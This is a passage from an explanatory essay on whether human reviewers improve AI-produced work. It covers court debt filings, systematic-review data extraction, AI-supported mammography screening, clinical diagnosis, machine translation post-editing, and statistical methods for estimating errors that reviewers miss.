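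| Requirement | Students alone, correct | Assistant alone, correct | Students with assistant, correct | Errors removed, against students alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved, and claim filed within four years | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% |
| Balance proved as of the lender's write-off | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% |
| Debtor's last known address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% |
| Every later owner of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% |
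| Contract or statement showing agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| Sworn declaration from someone who knows the records | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% |

Only the first three error reductions were statistically significant. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy rose from about 88.4% to 93.7%, so the students' errors fell by nearly half. They also worked about a quarter faster.

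However, the assistant alone averaged about 92.7% accuracy, so more than four of the 5.3 points would have come from using it unchecked. The students added about one point, which was not a significant difference, and on the last requirement they did slightly worse than the assistant.

The published rates imply that without the assistant, the students missed 22 of 89 defects and wrongly marked a requirement as unmet about 144 times. With it, they missed 14 defects and wrongly marked one as unmet about 76 times. Nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from rejecting fewer good papers, which helps the companies more than the debtors.

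The court has the reverse problem. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had major defects. The assistant might help court staff catch more additional defects than it helped the students catch, since staff start from a lower catch rate. But staff have only four minutes per case, so they might accept its recommendations too readily. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should help show which happens.

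### Copying data out of medical studies

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, often a medical one. Someone has to copy each study's details and results into standard tables, a step called data extraction. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes two usual procedures, in which either two people extract the data independently or one person extracts them and another verifies the result.

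In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of extracting data in six ongoing reviews. Versions of the model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Judges who didn't know which method had produced which table assessed 9,341 items from 63 studies.

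The verified machine extraction was wrong for 9.0% of the items and the human extraction for 11.0%, a difference of roughly 190 items. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. Using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which is a stronger reason to use it than the gain in accuracy.

Most errors with both methods were missing items. The recorded values were correct about 99% of the time. A verifier who checks each entry against the original paper will therefore find little to correct, and may never notice the missing items.

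If the people working without AI followed one of the two usual procedures, a model and one person did slightly better than two people, which is more impressive than a gain of two points suggests. But Gartlehner and colleagues compared only these two methods, so the trial can't show how much the verifier contributed.

Tests of models alone give only a rough idea of how much a verifier has to correct. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of background details without error and GPT-4o extracted 81.6%. For the studies' outcomes, which matter more to a review's conclusions, GPT-4o's figure was only 64.4%. A verifier working with models of that generation therefore probably had many errors to correct.

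Newer models leave reviewers less to correct. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on an orthopaedic review, and at least one of the models was fully correct in over 95% of fields. A person choosing between the two answers could at best match that rate, and only by picking the right one every time they differed.

### Two radiologists, or one with software

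In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. It therefore compared machine-assisted work with manual work checked by a second person, which most studies of machine-assisted work don't do.

In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software mainly replaced the second reader for women at lower risk. A radiologist still read every image, which is a different job from correcting a finished draft.

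Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These include the cancers that the radiologists missed.

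*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.41). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. AI support narrowly passed this test, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

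Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections with AI did not come with more false alarms.

The gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to the women. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But only 11 fewer cancers were found between screenings in the AI group. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. According to Lund University, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

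The trial is still strong evidence that, for most women, one radiologist with good software can replace two working without it. It had no group that relied on software alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary.

### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them were a form of human review.

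The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| The combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
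| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

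The first two rows correspond to the two meanings of "helps" for an organisation that already has people doing the work. AI improved those people's work, but on average the organisation would have got even better results by using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

That second comparison is rather strict. It uses whichever scored better, which slightly overstates the winner's accuracy whenever chance has affected the scores. An organisation has to choose beforehand, and may not know whether its staff or its software is more accurate.

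"Deciding" means choosing from a fixed set of options, such as whether a hotel review is fake, while "creating" means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creating comes from only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is well supported (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that AI can fill in the routine parts of creative work, leaving people to do what they are better at. In most of the decision experiments, both the person and the AI made the whole decision.

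Post-editing involves both producing open-ended text and making decisions. When the draft is good, the linguist spends most of her time deciding whether to leave a sentence alone, so the more favourable figure may not apply to her.

### Were the systems too old and the tasks too short?

Most of these experiments came before ChatGPT or soon after it, and few used language models. Results showed some sign of change even within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022 and 2023 studies alone showed no overall loss or gain compared with the human or the machine working alone, whichever was better.

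The losses persisted with newer systems. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20.

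The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten results came with a test of the AI alone. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest. The "newer" work may not cover the latest models, because the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they tested.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to copying out their statistics. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company rechecked 30 more. The model's decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers. The researchers call their own checks a "sanity check", which seems fair. The update's result still matches that of the earlier analysis, for which people read the papers.

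The complaint about short tasks is stronger. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases, and never learned which of their answers were right. They therefore had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

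Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants got the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without such feedback they did worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help people who can find out whether the AI was right, but mislead others.

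None of the ten papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the tasks with feedback may just have suited people better. The objection still makes the 2024 result a weaker guide to how experienced staff would perform. It applies less to a hospital translator who has years of practice at translating but perhaps very little feedback on her reviewing, since she usually hears about a missed error only if a family complains.

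### Doctors with and without a language model

The best-known cases of people doing worse with a model than the model does alone come from diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and half had only those sources. Experts scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing who had written each answer.

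The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists Goh and colleagues' explanations for why GPT-4 hardly changed the physicians' results. Physicians may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review stresses that nobody tested any of these explanations.

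In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem by changing how physicians used the model. Their version of GPT-4 made its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians worked through cases in the same format. Some saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

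Physicians with ordinary resources scored 75%. With the model, they scored 85% if it went first and 82% if it went second. The model alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract, which was not significantly better than the scores of physicians who used it. Working with the model closed most of the gap, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the model's own score. That score is based on only 30 answers.

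Everett and colleagues could see what the second opinion changed in the group of physicians who gave their own opinion first. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So physicians do follow good advice, at least when software shows them the disagreement. The physician may also influence the model, since there were signs that it adjusted its supposedly independent diagnosis to what the physician had written.

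The size of the benefit varies widely between studies. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Seeing each case a second time may account for a little of this. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the model's standard output raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5. Either gain could be due to chance.

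Two recent syntheses in medicine largely agree with the general ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. They also report that models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, concludes that AI helps clinicians, junior ones most, but that clinicians and AI together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow.

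One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people who solved problems with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 16. The paper attributes the benefit to people's skill at getting answers from the model, checking them for errors and relying on them only as much as is justified.

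### Why it matters who is better alone

The 2024 analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows the pattern more clearly. The experiment used the same design and equally accurate software for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The table lists two of these tasks alongside the other studies that tested all three conditions.

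| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Checking debt cases | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |

With the birds, people who were better than the software did even better with its help. With the hotel reviews, people did much better with the software than alone, but worse than the software did by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They didn't test this, but some arithmetic shows what would have to be true.

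If the person's errors and the software's errors are unrelated, both would be right on about 40 of 100 hotel reviews, both would be wrong on 12, and they would disagree about 48. The software would be right in 33 of those 48, so always deferring to it gives the 73% in the table. The participants scored 69%, which would mean they settled only about 29 of the disagreements correctly.

Of 100 birds, the person and the software would disagree about 36, and the person would be right about 22 of these. To reach 90% accuracy overall, participants must have resolved about 31 of the 36 disagreements correctly. They evidently knew when they were unsure of a bird and let the software decide. With hotel reviews, which people judged only slightly better than chance, they could not tell when their own judgment was unreliable.

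Hard cases tend to be hard for everyone, so the true numbers of disagreements were probably lower. But the break-even condition still applies to any reviewer who can overrule a machine.

A reviewer can improve on the machine's work by using information the machine lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined a child may know that the draft lists the wrong medicine, regardless of what is in the records.

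The law students had no such advantage, because the assistant had searched the same files. But they could easily tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since confirming the date of a last payment on a quoted page takes seconds, while finding it in 55 pages is slow. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they also accepted a few that students without it had avoided. Complex diagnoses can seldom be checked so quickly, and a physician who doubts the model's answer may have little to compare it with except her own first impression.

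Review also loses some of the benefit of having two judgements. Berger and colleagues note that people and AI reliably do better together when each answers independently and a formula combines the answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an example with more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of either kind because the two make different errors that cancel out. A reviewer who reads the machine's draft first will tend to share its errors, so fewer of them cancel out.

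The same pattern would explain why editors improved GPT-4o's poor Armenian notes so much. The pooled experiments suggest that when a system translates better than the person checking it, that person's changes may reduce accuracy overall.

### What average accuracy leaves out

But organisations have reasons to keep a person in the process besides raising average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where law, ethics or safety prevents a machine from deciding alone, the useful comparison is with people working unaided. Reviewed work is usually better than unaided work. In the Los Angeles system, the court's attorneys and judges make the final decision, so it makes sense to ask whether the assistant improves their decisions.

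A named reviewer also gives people someone to hold responsible. A debtor who loses part of her wages can ask a judge to explain the decision and reverse it, which is valuable even if the judge is no more accurate than the software. But that value depends on the reviewer having actually considered the case. The doctors who signed notes that still contained a transcriptionist's question marks were formally accountable for them, but their signatures did not protect anyone from the errors.

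The reply also considers that a machine may be right more often than a person yet occasionally make a disastrous mistake that any competent person would catch. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this could justify including people even if they lower average accuracy, and suggest judging systems by both the likelihood and the severity of their errors.

In the debt cases, average accuracy barely reflected a large improvement for the people being overcharged. When students judged whether a company had asked for more than its original claim, their accuracy was 91% with the assistant and 90% without it. But those with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, while those without it caught 11. The students with the assistant also raised a few more false alarms. This comparison shows how the assistant affected the students' work, but not whether the students caught severe errors that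 the assistant would have missed.

Reviewers may not stop the rare disasters, since people tend to miss rare errors and a severe one can look ordinary.

Testing whether review reduces dangerous errors is also very expensive. Suppose one machine-translated discharge note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error and reviewers catch half of these errors. A trial with 20,000 reviewed notes and 20,000 unreviewed ones would find about 10 dangerous errors in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference just short of statistical significance. The MASAI trial followed nearly 106,000 women and couldn't establish whether AI support reduced interval cancers. Hospitals are unlikely to run trials that large on their Somali translations.

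## What makes review catch more errors?

Even without a large trial, a hospital can change how a linguist works through a draft and measure what she misses.

### Showing reviewers where to look

Software can highlight the words most likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer gives them more attention. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The other 18 helped to prepare the highlights or judged the results.

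Six of the 24 translators, three for each language, saw no highlights. Another six saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The other 12 saw automatic highlights, based either on a quality-estimation program or on a measure of the translation system's uncertainty. The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers. The table shows how many of these the translators edited, and how many errors of all kinds remained in a sample of their finished work, averaged over the three translators in each group.

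| Highlights | Planted errors edited | Errors left in Italian (major) | Errors left in Dutch (major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | – | 150 (55) | 134 (39) |
| None | 44% | 98 (19) | 101 (24) |
| From earlier editors | 63% | 44 (6) | 120 (32) |
| From the system's uncertainty | 60% | 119 (42) | 84 (18) |
| From the quality-estimation program | 60% | 99 (28) | 134 (30) |

The results for planted errors suggest a real gain from highlights, but the other error counts don't consistently support it. Translations reviewed with highlights from earlier editors had far fewer errors in Italian but slightly more in Dutch. Across both languages, the groups with automatic highlights left more major errors than the group with no highlights. Each group had three people, so one careless translator could account for much of these differences.

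Some of the gain on planted errors also can't come from where the highlights were. One wrong acronym was left unmarked by both the earlier editors' highlights and the program's, yet some people in both highlight groups edited it, while nobody in the group without highlights did. Seeing colour on some words may have made these people more careful with the rest, or they may have been more careful people already.

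Reviewers don't always correct highlighted errors. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still left four in ten uncorrected. One planted error changed "no significant differences" in a medical abstract to "significant differences". Three of the six translators without highlights corrected it, compared with seven of the 18 with highlights, even though it was marked for 15 of those 18.

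The highlights didn't consistently make people faster. Two-thirds of the translators were slower on the medical texts with highlights than in their own later work without them, and some took twice as long. On the social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, but that doesn't necessarily mean they fixed more errors. The same is true of the changes that Wikipedia's translation tool requires. Several translators disliked the highlights, and one called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

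Better predictions might help reviewers catch more errors. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists corrected English machine translations of German radiology reports. They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but some contained serious errors. In one, "Mehrsklerosierung", a term for hardened tissue, became "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

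The researchers first tested whether software could pick out whole reports that needed review, meaning those that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. None of the methods did significantly better than guessing. The researchers then trained a model on the radiologists' corrections to predict which short stretches of text a radiologist would change. The model would rank a stretch that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed above one that fewer had changed about 73% of the time.

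Seibold and colleagues did not test whether showing these predictions to radiologists improves their review. The predictions may not help with the worst errors, because a model trained on corrections learns what reviewers already notice, and the errors that most need highlighting are the ones they overlook. The researchers partly addressed this by adding artificial errors to the training data, including altered numbers and negatives.

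### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers are less likely to anchor on a draft if they make their own judgment before reading it. If a reviewer has already written down seven days of medicine from the doctor's note and the draft says five, she will see the conflict at once and have to resolve it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation made them less likely to over-rely on it.

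The order also matters for less formal judgements. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an online shopping experiment in which AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when the summary came first, especially if it was negative. The summary had much less effect once people had read the reviews themselves.

Deciding first takes more effort. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, participants in a Harvard experiment disliked being made to think first, and those already inclined to think hard gained the most. A hospital that requires reviewers to decide first may therefore help its most careful reviewers most.

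Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's answer can also lose the benefit of good advice. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between physicians who saw the model's diagnosis before making their own and those who saw it afterward. But the physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took about a minute less per case, though that difference could be due to chance. The model in that trial performed better than unaided physicians, so following it too readily did little harm. With a weaker model, the physicians who decided first might have scored higher.

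In translation, a full independent judgement means translating the text from scratch, which took linguists about 17 minutes per discharge note instead of seven. Reading the English first does not seem to be enough, since it made no difference to how many errors students fixed in a study by Volkart and colleagues. A linguist could instead list the doses, dates and negatives in the English note before opening the Somali draft, then tick each one off in the draft. This would take a minute or two, but the idea needs testing.

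For yes-or-no decisions, an organisation can have a person and a model decide separately, then have a second person settle any disagreement. Berger (2026) analyses this scheme in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Suppose that the model and both people are right 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first person and the model agree on the right answer in 64, agree on a wrong one in 4, and disagree in 32. The second person reviews only those 32 and gets about 26 right, which brings the final accuracy to about 90%.

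*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that keeping the judgements separate in this way was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The advantage shrinks if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, because nobody looks again at cases where they agree. A hospital could use the scheme to decide whether a translated sentence is safe to send, but somebody would still have to correct the unsafe ones.

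### Letting the machine check the person

Having the machine check the person's work also makes the person judge first. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. An instruction to check his heart then appeared on her screen, because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day.

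The tool belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. It runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types, and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked, which they did in about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the written records of a set of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. For diagnosis, that meant one fewer visit with an error for every 18 visits. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

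A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had less encouraging results. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The officers with the AI tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The trial rules out a large benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

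The clinicians' response to the warnings may have limited the benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel considered their decision justified in 28%. So a machine that finds errors still depends on people to act on its warnings, and they may well be as selective about those warnings as they are about machine-written drafts.

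People may also follow the wrong warnings. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a model's comments. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Physicians who had examined the same patients judged both plans without knowing which was which, and saw little or no improvement. The model's suggestions were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

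Academic doctors who read only the written notes did prefer the revised plans. That casts some doubt on the first Kenyan result, which also came from written records, because a model can make a note more complete without improving the patient's care. Translation is less prone to this problem because a bilingual judge can compare the translation with the whole original.

The quality of the checker also matters. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) had six fairly small language models edit human translations from English into 54 languages. A scoring program rated each text from 0 (best) to 25 by comparing it with a version corrected by a second person. The human drafts averaged 3.02. Only the larger of two models from Google's Gemma 4 family improved on that, reaching 2.76 at best. The other five models made the drafts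 worse, and the weakest raised the score to 5.73.

The same Gemma model scored 3.32 when it translated from scratch, so the human draft with the model's edits beat both the human and the model working alone. The scoring probably understates the gain, because the second person had left more than half of the segments unchanged, and almost any change to those would have lowered the model's score. The models also tended to leave literal phrasing alone and rewrite idiomatic phrasing, while human editors do the reverse, so a translator using such a checker would have to reject some of its changes to her best sentences.

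### Do written critiques help?

A model can also point out problems in another machine's work and leave the decision to a person. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code that ChatGPT had produced. They reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the model found more bugs than people paid to review the code, but also invented some. People who worked with the critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

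That suits code, where a programmer can often test whether an alleged bug is real, but an English-speaking doctor can't test a claim about a Somali sentence. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, the written explanations led people to abandon right answers more often than back-translation did.

False reassurance may be more dangerous than a false alarm. Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security holes in computer code and gave the models notes from an analysis program. Some notes wrongly listed a safety check as present, and others wrongly listed one as missing. False reassurances cut the share of real holes the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because a model told that a check was missing tended to look for the check and find it.

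These reviewers were models, but radiologists also looked less at mammograms that an AI had failed to flag. A critique that only lists suspected errors and the passages they concern is probably safer than one that also marks the rest as fine. A green tick like the one in Penda's tool could likewise lead reviewers to check less carefully.

Warning the models to distrust the notes did not reliably help. Adding a separate step that tested each note against the code and then showed which notes were false raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false reassurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

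### When is a check worth the time?

Lijo tests his economic model of checking on a simple task. A machine writes a one-page brief with nine figures about three companies. The reviewer can look up each figure in the companies' filings in 3 minutes, and an error that gets through takes 10 hours to fix. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes, or 4.5% of those 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contain an error.

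The error rate above which checking saves time depends on how long the check takes, what share of errors it catches and how much time a missed error wastes. If a missed error again wastes 10 hours, a linguist who needs seven minutes per discharge note and catches half of the errors would save time overall when more than about 2.3% of drafts were faulty. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.23%. The harm from a wrong dose for a child is hard to express in hours, which is an argument for checking such notes even when errors are very rare.

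Lijo's experiment tested an AI reviewer, a version of Claude, rather than people. The reviewer's instructions included these costs and an error rate for the drafts. It behaved much as the arithmetic suggests, except that in 96% of reviews it looked up either every figure or none. Partial checks would have been useful, since the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors when Lijo limited it to one lookup and 48% when the limit was three.

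When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, though 30% actually were, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no wrong figure survived. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so wrong figures survived only because it hadn't looked up those lines. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

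In the underlying model, trusting the machine too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If finding an error takes five minutes, as in Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the machine is ten times better than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. One who believes it is ten times worse loses about seven. A reviewer who doesn't know the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

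The model also predicts that fewer errors get through when checking is easier. The Los Angeles court assistant made checking easier by linking each recommendation to the quoted page. Paying people for accuracy looks less promising, at least in the study by Beck and colleagues, where a bonus had no consistent effect.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

Reviewers need to know how often the machine is wrong, and managers need to know how often the reviewers are wrong, so someone has to measure both. One way is to plant errors in ordinary work, as the experiments did. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in a month's drafts and its linguists fix 12 of them, or 60%. If they also fix 30 real errors in the same drafts, those are probably about 60% of the real errors, so the drafts contained about 50 real errors and about 20 remain.

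Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors that put another company's figure in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A hospital that plants misspelt names will learn little about whether reviewers catch dropped negatives. It must also record every planted error and remove any that reviewers miss before a family sees the note.

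Blind re-checking estimates the error rate without planting errors. A second linguist compares a random sample of finished notes with the English, without knowing who or what wrote the notes. If she finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of notes in the sample, with 95% confidence. For example, 300 error-free notes put the rate below 1%. It takes about 67 error-free drafts to show that a machine's error rate is below Lijo's 4.5% threshold, under which nobody needs to check its drafts.

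But the second linguist misses errors too. If she catches only half, 300 apparently clean notes show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The rule also applies only to the languages and types of note in the sample, so the hospital would have to repeat the work for Armenian.

Two reviewers who check the same drafts separately can provide an estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first linguist finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first has found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests that she catches 75% of errors. Her 30 would then be 75% of the total, so the drafts had about 40 errors:

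30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves about four that neither found.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second linguist is no more likely to find an error the first found than one the first missed. Some errors are harder to notice than others, which usually breaks this assumption. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 fluent omissions that neither linguist would notice. The two lists would stay the same, so the estimate would still be four errors left, when the true number is 24.

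Such shared blind spots are common. The seven planted errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's test of peer review were all omissions, and many of Yamada's students misread the same English phrase. For two similar reviewers, the estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. If a translator finds mostly wording errors and a doctor finds mostly medical errors, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high. That pair would still be the better choice, because together they find more errors.

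The two must also work separately. In breast screening, the second reader often sees the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which radiologists acting as second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI as a wrong one from another radiologist. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or the radiologists may have been more willing to disagree with it. Either way, a second reader who starts from the first one's answer is reviewing that answer, so the overlap between their findings can't show how many errors both missed.

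Seeding can reveal a blind spot that the overlap doesn't show. If the hospital plants ten dropped clauses and neither linguist finds any, it knows that the estimate of four leaves out errors of this kind, and that a third linguist with the same training probably won't help. Software could then match the two texts clause by clause, and the linguists could check every clause that seems to have no counterpart.
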